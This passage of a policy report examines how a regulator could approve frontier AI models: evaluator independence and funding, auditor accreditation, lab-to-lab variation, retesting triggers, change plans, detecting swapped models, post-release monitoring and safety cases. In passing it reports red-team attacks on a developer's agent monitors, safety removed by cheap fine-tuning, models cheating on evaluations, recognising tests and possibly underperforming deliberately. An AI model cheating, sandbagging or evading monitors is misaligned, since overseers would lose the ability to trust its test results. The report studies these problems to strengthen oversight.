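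METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. METR also receives free model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses, which it uses for both research and evaluations. Such a nonprofit does not risk losing fees, but a company it offends could stop inviting it to conduct evaluations.

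That dependence can affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report on the Hugging Face attack. They said they had left out nothing else important to their conclusions. An auditor with statutory access would not have needed to weigh that risk.

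A regulator could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging developers a levy, paying auditors from it, and assigning them to developers itself. Random rechecks would matter as much as payment. Suppose an auditor gains G, perhaps in future contracts, from giving a developer an undeserved pass, and loses L if caught. If the regulator rechecks a fraction q of audits and always catches a false pass when it does, honesty is more profitable only if q × L exceeds G. With one audit in five rechecked, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter false passes. If rechecks catch only half of the false passes they examine, it has to be more than ten times the gain.

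Government testers need checking as well. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified threshold for dangerous cyber capability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the agency would catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to government.

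These centres have staff and secure buildings, and their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. They are less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense. The department sponsors several of the centres and would appoint the assessors under the proposal. The centres could probably find technical errors in the NSA's tests, but would be in a weaker position to challenge a decision that the department wanted. Using a centre with another sponsor, or getting a second opinion from the civilian standards agency NIST, would reduce this conflict of interest.

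### Finding competent auditors

Random assignment works only if the regulator has several competent auditors to choose from. An auditor of a frontier developer needs people who can bring out a model's full ability, attack its safeguards, examine its internals, and judge evidence from biology or cybersecurity. Many of those people work for the developers. AVERI planned a staff of only 14, and Fortune (2026) identified finding enough qualified auditors as an obstacle to AVERI's plans.

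Small teams can still find important faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published similar results from three weeks of tests at OpenAI by one METR employee and one Redwood employee.

Auditors also have to protect confidential information. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed the organisation's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But an auditor that worked inside every leading developer would hold details of their unreleased models and unrepaired flaws, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

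Regulators in other fields use accreditation to decide whom to trust. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods and records, and can withdraw its approval. ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to show that their methods suit their purpose and to estimate the uncertainty of their results. Brundage and colleagues want a similar scheme for AI auditors, with separate endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

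The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by leading AI companies, describes outside assessment more modestly, as something that can complement internal safety work "where appropriate" but not replace it. The Forum is right that developers should not leave safety to outside assessors. For an approval decision, however, the regulator, not the applicant, has to decide where an outside assessment is appropriate.

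### How laboratory fraud changed drug testing

Independent laboratories can cheat too. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories did a large share of the animal testing that US regulators used to make decisions about drugs and pesticides. In 1976, FDA investigators began to uncover fabricated results and studies in which dead animals had been replaced without any record. Staff had recorded animals as "TBD" when they were "too badly decomposed" to examine. A court convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud in 1983.

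In 1978 the FDA issued rules called Good Laboratory Practice. They let an inspector reconstruct what happened in an experiment, but they do not specify which experiments to run. Most of the rules have a close equivalent for AI evaluations.

| Good Laboratory Practice | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| A written plan before the study starts | Tasks, settings and scoring rules registered before the first run |
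| One named study director | One person answerable for the whole evaluation |
| A quality unit separate from the study staff | Staff who check transcripts and scores but did not design the test |
| Stored raw data and specimens | Full transcripts, the test software and the exact model weights |
| Inspections, with power to disqualify a laboratory | Unannounced access to logs, with loss of accreditation for fraud |

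Rules like these would make it harder for a developer to test in secret and submit only the luckiest run. Hidden runs should be easier to detect than hidden animal studies were, because each run of a large model leaves records of the computing it used. An inspector could compare those records with the list of evaluations the developer submitted.

A test can be carefully documented and still not be worth running. In a dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, Myers and colleagues (2009) argued that regulators had given too much weight to industry studies because those studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a standard for conducting and documenting research, and too little to academic studies with more sensitive methods. An AI regulator could similarly give too much weight to a well-documented benchmark that has little to do with harm.

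### When laboratories test the same model

Two honest and competent laboratories can get different results. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in a pilot for an international network of such institutes. They found that small differences in method and the techniques suppliers use to make a model run more efficiently could both affect the results. A regulator comparing two reports on "Llama 3.1" might therefore be comparing slightly different systems.

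The American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same month. The model scored below human experts on questions about biological research, but above them in some cases when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Testing it without the tools would have made it look less capable. Scoring rules can change the result even more, as they did when METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three different ways.

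Later joint exercises have covered AI agents, which can act through software as well as answer questions. In 2025, members of the network tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, mainly to improve their shared methods and not to rank models. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (*A five-step roadmap*) mentions that Korea and Singapore have since completed joint tests of whether agents leak data.

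A protocol reduces these differences by fixing details that laboratories would otherwise choose. For a frontier model, it would specify the exact version, the tools and instructions, the token budget, the number of attempts, and what counts as success, refusal or cheating. A reporting rule would then require each laboratory to include every run and list any departures from the protocol.

Comparison tests show how much results still vary between laboratories that follow the same protocol. Suppose six laboratories each give a model 10,000 tasks under the same protocol, and find that it breaks a rule 14, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 24 times per 1,000 tasks. The average is 18, and chance alone would give each result a standard error of about 1.3. The standard deviation between the laboratories is 3.4, so most of the variation comes from how they ran the test.

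A regulator with a limit of 25 would need to allow for variation between laboratories. If it considered only chance, it might accept a result of 22 from a single laboratory, because two standard errors above 22 is still just under 25. Once it includes the variation between laboratories, it should accept a single result only up to about 18, though it could accept an average of up to 22 across all six. Six laboratories give only a rough estimate of the variation, so a cautious regulator would leave a wider margin.

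Organisers of such comparisons usually give each laboratory a score, z = (x − m)/σ, where x is its result, m is the accepted value and σ is the variation they consider tolerable. A score above 3 or below −3 normally means the laboratory must find out what went wrong. If σ is 2 in this example, the laboratory that reported 24 scores exactly 3.

That method needs a change for capability evaluations. A chemistry laboratory that reports far more lead in a sample than every other laboratory has probably made a mistake. But if one laboratory gets a model to complete a cyberattack and five do not, the five may have tried less hard. The regulator should check the successful run for cheating and errors and, if it is genuine, conclude that the model has the capability, because averaging the six results would hide it.

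Organisers could also test auditors on models with known flaws, as Marks and colleagues did. They would give each applicant for accreditation several models, some with a hidden fault and some without, and count the applicant's missed faults and false alarms. If an auditor found 9 of 10 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would be roughly 60% to 98%, so a demanding scheme would need dozens of models. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

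### The state of the standards

In the United States, work on AI testing and standards is voluntary. NIST drafts guidance on benchmarks and runs a "Zero Draft" project, which writes early versions of AI standards in the hope of speeding up the formal process. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, but it cannot compel a developer to take part.

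The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in 2023. Companies can be certified as following it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify them. Certification covers a company's procedures for identifying and controlling risks. It does not show that a particular model passed any test, so a certified developer could still release a dangerous model. ISO committees have also been working on standards for testing AI systems.

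The European Union relies on standards more directly. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements. These standards mainly cover systems for uses such as hiring or credit, not frontier models. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice, under which developers agree to outside evaluation with some exceptions. Fortune reports that some readers think the Act and the code imply a need for independent auditors.

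None of these documents gives a laboratory a complete protocol for measuring whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A regulator could write one itself, as car regulators did for emissions, but it would have to avoid giving developers a fixed test to prepare for. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU kept its laboratory test, which makes cars easy to compare, and added measurements on real roads, where traffic and weather vary. An AI regulator could similarly publish its procedures and scoring rules but keep the tasks secret, replace them regularly, and compare the results with records of how the model behaves in use.

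## Which model version is approved, and when it must be tested again

A protocol that fixes a model's version, tools and token budget lets a regulator compare results from two laboratories, but those results cover only one configuration, meaning a set of weights run with particular instructions, tools, computing budget and safeguards, for particular users. For example, if testers find no jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, that is no evidence about Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

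An approval therefore has to state the configuration it covers, much as a drug's label states the dose and use. *Certified Safe* proposes a "model deployment card" that would list the conditions under which a developer may legally deploy the model. Many ordinary changes could later take the model outside those conditions.

| Change after approval | Evidence it can undermine |
|---|---|
| Further training, even on harmless data | Tests of refusals and behaviour |
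| New standing instructions | Behaviour tests |
| New tools or a larger computing budget | Capability tests |
| A new or retuned classifier | Jailbreak searches and checks on harmless requests |
| Access for a wider group of users | The threat model and uplift studies |

Users would never see some of the changes that matter. *Update Opacity* (2026), which classifies changes to high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, includes two examples, new data sources and relabelled training data. Changes can also interact. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, two models may interpret the same instructions differently, so a business that changes the model has to retest every instruction, even if the wording hasn't changed. If the business wants to change both the model and the instructions, the guide advises testing the new model with the old instructions first, so that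 it can tell which change caused a new fault.

### A small change that undid safety training

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little further training it takes to make a model unsafe. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful answers through the company's public customisation service, for less than $0.20. In tests on a set of harmful requests, the share that received the most harmful grade of answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

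Those ten examples were a deliberate attack, but training without harmful intent also weakened safety. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on a standard collection of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Both models are long out of date, so a regulator could not apply these figures to current ones. The experiments still show that the amount of data or money a change requires is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

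### Deciding when to test again

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because developers know roughly how much they use. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The original developer's own further training never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). These rules determine who carries the legal duties. If the one-third threshold were also used to trigger retesting,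 it would miss training on Qi and colleagues' ten examples, which falls far below it. It would also miss a larger token budget, which can make a model more capable without further training.

A capability trigger responds more directly to danger. The developer runs quick tests often and full tests when the scores rise far enough. The South Korean company Naver planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to developers' safety policies, records that the company later replaced the performance trigger with assessments before and after launch. Capability triggers can miss changes that make a model less likely to refuse requests, or more likely to break rules, without changing its abilities.

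Testing at fixed intervals catches changes outside the model that both other triggers miss, such as a new jailbreak or a better scaffold published while the weights stay the same. Under the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers update their risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a more capable model arriving within a month. Not every developer has committed to a schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's policy at 0% for evaluation frequency because it specified neither a compute step nor an interval.

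The Code combines all these triggers. Developers run light tests at points they choose, based for example on time, computing power or the number of people with access. They must redo the full assessment when they have reasonable grounds to think that a change, an incident or a better test method has materially undermined their case for safety. If they make the change deliberately, they must finish the assessment before releasing it. This is sensible for a voluntary code, but it lets the developer judge what is material, which an approval regulator would want to settle beforehand.

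### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI include a "predetermined change control plan" in their original application. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that when an update fails the plan's criteria, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not release the update.

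*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets that the FDA had accepted for the original, on patients whose data had not been used in retraining. The developers also had to confirm that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

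A plan does not give a manufacturer blanket permission to let a device keep learning by itself, add new uses or replace the model without restriction, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 had one. The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider of a high-risk system defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

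The procedure would transfer to frontier models more easily than the contents of the plans would. Fibresolve does one job, and its developers can compare its answers with patients' established diagnoses. But developers of general-purpose models often update them to add abilities that nobody can list beforehand. A plan could cover narrow changes, such as retuning a classifier, rewording the standing instructions or compressing a model so that it needs less computing power. A newly trained base model, a new kind of tool or a large increase in computing power would need a fresh application.

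Even narrow changes require large tests. Suppose the approved version breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, and the plan allows an update only if the 95% confidence interval for the update's rate stays below 2 in 1,000. In a test of 10,000 tasks, the update could break the rule at most 11 times and still pass. An update as safe as the approved version would fail about 30% of the time by chance. With 20,000 tasks, it would fail only about 5% of the time.

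The regulator also has to judge each update against the version it approved. If each update were allowed to be 20% worse than the one before, ten updates could make the model about six times as bad.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests treating the accuracy of a regularly retrained system as a property of the training recipe, because testing one version does not show how accurate the next will be. A developer could retrain a model 19 times by the same recipe and test every version. The twentieth would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being worse than all the others. Developers can afford this many runs for light customisation, but not for training a frontier model from scratch.

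### Testing time and the pace of releases

According to SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, the US government had wanted 90 days to review new frontier models and the industry reportedly wanted 14. The June 2026 executive order settled on up to 30 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the review procedure in August but did not publish it.

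Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every 12 days. If each review took 30 days, the government would be reviewing two or three of Google's models at any time, besides those of other companies. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, and its results came out six months later. At that pace, Google would have released about 19 models between the trial's first session and the publication of its results.

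Security specialists who spoke to SC Media disagreed about whether a month is long enough for testing. Klaas Meinke of Hadrian thought it was, because the dangers are known categories and the tests are fairly simple to run once a framework exists. Diana Kelley of Noma Security replied that risks develop after release, as businesses connect a model to their data and let it run code. Meinke's view is reasonable for tests that already exist. Under the EU's Code, 20 business days is likewise appropriate for most evaluations. But a month is far too short to recruit novices for an uplift trial, or to build another cyber range like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months.

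Software can run question sets, cyber ranges, stored jailbreaks and simulations of past conversations within hours or days. Expert attacks, uplift trials and audits depend on people and take longer, so a regulator with a 30-day deadline would be tempted to reuse old results. The Code allows reuse for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different risks and know of no difference that could make the new model materially more dangerous. The developer can then also skip outside evaluators.

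This route suits a cheaper or smaller version of an approved model. It rarely suits a new flagship, since developers usually release one because it is more capable. It can also miss worse behaviour or weaker safeguards, which may not affect the benchmark scores. Some reference models have little evidence to support them, because a model already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment.

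If a developer updates the AI grader along with the model, a better score may come from either change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses this problem for medical systems, along with evidence that graders from different model families make some of the same errors. It reports that the FDA has suggested running benchmarks again after a generative AI device changes, and has asked how to evaluate an AI that supervises another. A regulator could keep a sample of old answers that people have marked, and have each new grader mark the same answers.

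A regulator with a veto could also make developers wait. The 1938 law that created drug approval gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, Congress extended this to 180 days and required proof that drugs work. Developers who needed approval for every release would probably combine small improvements into fewer, larger releases. The public would get useful models later, and foreign rivals might gain ground, so a regulator should reserve the longest tests for models that could do the most harm.

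### Weights that anyone can download

In 1937, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors to collect a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. Inspectors could not recall an AI model this way after thousands of people had copied its weights.

A regulator that approves the release of a model's weights also permits every configuration that anyone might later build, including with better tools than exist today. Rules on people who modify the model would do little to limit these configurations, since most modifications fall well below the EU's one-third threshold. The American review excludes open models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. An approval regime should be stricter with open models than with hosted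 ones, because it cannot correct a mistaken approval. It could require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for some months, then decide whether to allow the release of the weights after seeing how people use and attack the model.

### Use inside the company

Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it. In 2026, models attacked real organisations from inside test environments, so harm can occur before anyone applies for approval. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the main challenges for approval regulation.

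California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Blaze reports that the US government's review goes further by limiting employees' use of a new model during the 30 days, but they may already have used it for months by then. A regulator could require a first set of tests before a developer gives a model to large numbers of staff or lets it act on company systems unsupervised, and a full set before release.

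### Serving a different model from the one tested

In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. A developer could similarly submit a cautious version to a regulator and sell a more helpful one.

A company may substitute a different model without intending to cheat. It may compress the approved model to save money, or send some requests to a smaller one when its computers are busy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave a measurably different pattern of answers.

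Regulators could use the same method. They would store the tested version's answers to a set of prompts, send the same prompts to the public service, and compare the results statistically. The prompts would need to come from accounts that look ordinary, because a dishonest developer could otherwise recognise the inspector, as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. Inspectors could also compare a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with one taken during testing. A match would show that the weights are the same, but not whether the safeguards have changed.

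### Monitoring after release

Test results before release are predictions, which the regulator can check only by watching what happens after release. Incident reports are the simplest source of that evidence. Developers who follow the EU's Code must make a first report within two days if their model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten if it contributes to a death. SB 53 generally allows 15 days for critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on that law, presents it as a way to gather evidence and check developers' claims, and urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

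An incident count means little unless regulators also know how much the system was used. Twenty harmful failures in a million tasks would be much worse than twenty in a billion. Each report also has to identify the configuration involved, since a hundred reports about "ChatGPT" might concern a dozen different models, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can pool data only from products that are sufficiently alike.

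Usage studies measure the missing rate. Suppose a developer predicted three serious violations per million tasks, and auditors find 12 in a random sample of a million. If the prediction were right, the chance of finding at least 12 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The regulator would have good reason to reopen the approval and distrust the test it relied on. Such studies work best for faults that can be detected in the conversation, and may miss a criminal who splits a project between several accounts.

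A developer can also release a model in stages. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) mentions that OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks that summer, and criticises the government for not publishing how it selects organisations for early access. Approved organisations can find accidents and common faults, but they are unlikely to include the people most determined to misuse the model. A first stage with little reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work.

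If monitoring finds a serious fault, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, even about users' harmful ideas. The update had done well in automated tests and a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. A regulator could make withdrawal easier by requiring developers to keep the last approved version ready to replace a faulty one.

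All this depends on developers continuing to collect evidence once they have permission to sell. Drug companies' record is a warning. Five years after the 2008 approvals, they had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies, and had submitted another eight for review. For about 90% of the post-approval studies between 1990 and 2004, companies had agreed to do the work but were not legally required to, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. An AI regulator could make monitoring a condition of approval, and let the approval lapse after six months unless the developer submits the results. Waiting five years would be too long, because the developer would probably have replaced the model many times by then.

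## Combining test results into a case for approval

The published test results for GPT-6 Astra support different decisions. The model took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, which counts against releasing it, but four companies failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which counts in favour. Apollo's behaviour tests were largely inconclusive because the model so often recognised them as tests. Averaging these results would make no sense, since strong safeguards against criminals do not stop a model from doing harm that nobody asked for. A regulator needs some way to reach one decision from the separate results.

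Other industries offer two models. In US aircraft certification, the regulator draws up a list of requirements and the manufacturer shows that its design meets each one. In a safety case, the developer argues that its system is safe enough for a stated use and supplies evidence for each step of the argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and developers are supposed to keep them up to date until they retire the system.

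### Certification against a list

The FAA's requirements for aircraft are very specific. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The agency adds "special conditions" for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador adapts this process to AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

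| Step | What the developer supplies | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Training authorisation | The design, a training schedule, forecasts of ability, and safety and security measures | Decides whether training may start |
| List of requirements | Information about the model as it develops | Writes the conditions for release |
| Test plan | At least one experiment for each requirement | Checks that success would show compliance |
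| Proof of compliance | Results, and arguments linking them to the requirements | Repeats some tests and examines the arguments |
| Deployment conditions | Monitoring, regular retesting and incident reports | Sets the permitted uses, and can suspend or revoke approval |

To get permission to train, the developer forecasts how the model will score at several points during training, with a range for each forecast. If a result falls outside its range, the developer must revise the later forecasts. In extreme cases the regulator can pause training, for example if the model matches the best existing models a third of the way through. The developer and regulator agree on the requirements and the test plan while training continues, which reduces the delay before release.

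After training, the developer runs the agreed tests. The regulator repeats a representative sample of them, preferably without announcing which, and can add its own private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can modify the model or propose a more limited use. Changing the model requires repeating many of the earlier tests, so Salvador expects that developers may prefer to limit the use.

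Salvador wants a list of specific, testable requirements that covers everything that matters, but these aims conflict. "The model must refuse 99% of these 2,000 requests" is easy to check but covers only those requests. "The model must not give serious help with a cyberattack" covers far more, but no single experiment can show that a model meets it. For such broad requirements, Salvador has the developer combine several results into a structured argument, which is a small safety case. A regulator using such a list could therefore still have to judge arguments.

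### Which parts are hardest

Salvador grades twelve challenges by how far they threaten the scheme. "Shallow" challenges have workable solutions, "deep" ones need much more work before the scheme could succeed, and "blurry" ones could prove to be either shallow or deep.

| Grade | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Shallow | Secret training of large models; a growing number of firms; burdens on small firms |
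| Blurry | Faked results; neglect of required safety measures; putting numbers on risk; hiring experts |
| Deep | Unapproved use, including swapping one model for another; writing the requirements; showing compliance; a computing threshold that becomes outdated; delays that weaken the US lead in AI |

Writing the requirements is hard mainly because regulators must list the ways a model could do harm. The FAA can do this for aircraft. Its officials know from experience that pilots may become incapacitated, so they require an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. Nobody has comparable experience of AI disasters. Regulators may also assume that future harms will resemble past ones. Finally, a model could meet each requirement separately but fail when several things go wrong together.

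Salvador (2024) grades showing compliance as a "deep" problem because the tests are unreliable. Later evidence supports that grade, since models have saturated many tests and learned to recognise other tests.

Salvador calls quantifying risk blurry because approval may not require it. The rule about emergency lights, for example, contains no estimate of how many lives the lights will save. A regulator could also require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, provided the risk is not clearly unacceptable to begin with. Better ways of estimating risk may also emerge. These are good reasons not to demand a precise probability from every applicant, but whoever writes the list still needs at least a rough idea of the harm at stake to decide how strict it should be.

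### A small safety case

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They divide the top claim into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. They also record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The table shows their method applied to a small, invented model that runs only on its developer's computers. The top claim is that the model cannot give a person with few technical skills serious help with a cyberattack. "Serious help" means raising that person to the level of an apprentice security specialist.

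| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any serious attack by such a person involves finding or exploiting a software flaw | A threat model reviewed by outside specialists | Attackers have another route |
| 2. The test tasks are no harder than a real attack | Novices' and apprentices' results on the tasks | Real attacks allow shortcuts that the tasks do not |
| 3. Novices with the model perform well below apprentices | Novices solved 12% of the tasks and apprentices 45% | The sample was too small |
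| 4. Testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | Records of tools, budgets and further training | Someone builds a better scaffold, or the model held back |
| 5. The developer would notice a new kind of attack and withdraw the model in time | Monitoring records and a withdrawal drill | The attack does its damage first |

If sub-claim 1 is false, the case fails even if every test was accurate. For example, if the model could write emails so convincing that employees hand over their passwords, an attacker would not need a software flaw, and the novices' 12% score would not measure this danger. The developer could add tests of deceptive emails, but the case would then depend on there being no third route.

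Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for a model.

A safety case may be flawed, but it lets a regulator see where its argument is weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of one, with an explicit warning that it might be neither sufficient nor sound. A checklist might record that the developer had written a threat model and run an uplift study, but not whether the study covered the right threat. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this objection to documentation checklists and proposes an argued "Validity Case" instead, in which the evidence required depends on how severe and reversible an error would be.

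### How doubts add up

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, all of which must be true for the top claim to hold. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer can be only 0.95^5, or 77%, confident in the top claim. To be 95% confident in it, the reviewer would need about 99% confidence in each sub-claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation for one fragment of Goemans and colleagues' template. In that fragment, a developer claims it can take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned these steps confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also gave figures to four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all seven figures produced an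 overall confidence of about 20%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each, and the fragment is a small part of a full case.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts about the sub-claims. Five doubts of 5% come to 25%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 75%, regardless of how the sub-claims are related. In the fragment, the doubts came to more than 100%, so this method could not guarantee any confidence in the case.

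Multiplying the confidence levels can give too low a figure, because sub-claims are often true or false together. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff and budget may support detection, revision and withdrawal. If a single problem accounted for all the doubt about the five sub-claims above, the reviewer's confidence in the whole case would be 95%, not 77%.

Assuming independence is more dangerous when a developer presents several tests as backups for one another, because tests that share a weakness may provide little more evidence than one test alone. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 5% chance that the model deliberately underperforms on every test, all three will miss it at least 5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often.

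Multiplication also puts candid developers at a disadvantage, because each extra assumption they disclose lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify the numbers but thought that trying to estimate them improved the case. They cite Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method and advise using it mainly for less critical systems. A regulator would do better to use such figures to find the weakest sub-claim than to set a pass mark.

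### Putting a number on the harm

A safety case can show that a risk is "acceptable" only if someone has defined "acceptable". Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical threshold because they thought nobody could reliably measure a frontier model against one. A year later, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm in dollars in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

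One risk model covers nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. An attacker has to get through several stages, such as gaining entry and then moving through the network, so the chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. If AI raised each of the four main factors by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

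Test scores serve as evidence about these factors. Murray and colleagues took tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. A computer then drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible losses.

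Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the scenario that both groups assessed, their estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

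In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The biggest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs, the route that the small safety case above left out. In the other two scenarios the loss fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates. Narrowing a range can remove rare but very large losses, which lowers the average even if the typical attack is no less harmful.

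Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their scale also stops at the hardest task chosen from each benchmark, so it cannot distinguish between models that solve all of these tasks. The method is more useful for comparisons, such as finding the stage of an attack that AI makes easiest, where a safeguard would therefore help most.

Parry and colleagues' survey on biology asked people directly about the chance of an outbreak. This avoided multiplying many uncertain factors, but a reviewer cannot see which step in the respondents' reasoning is wrong.

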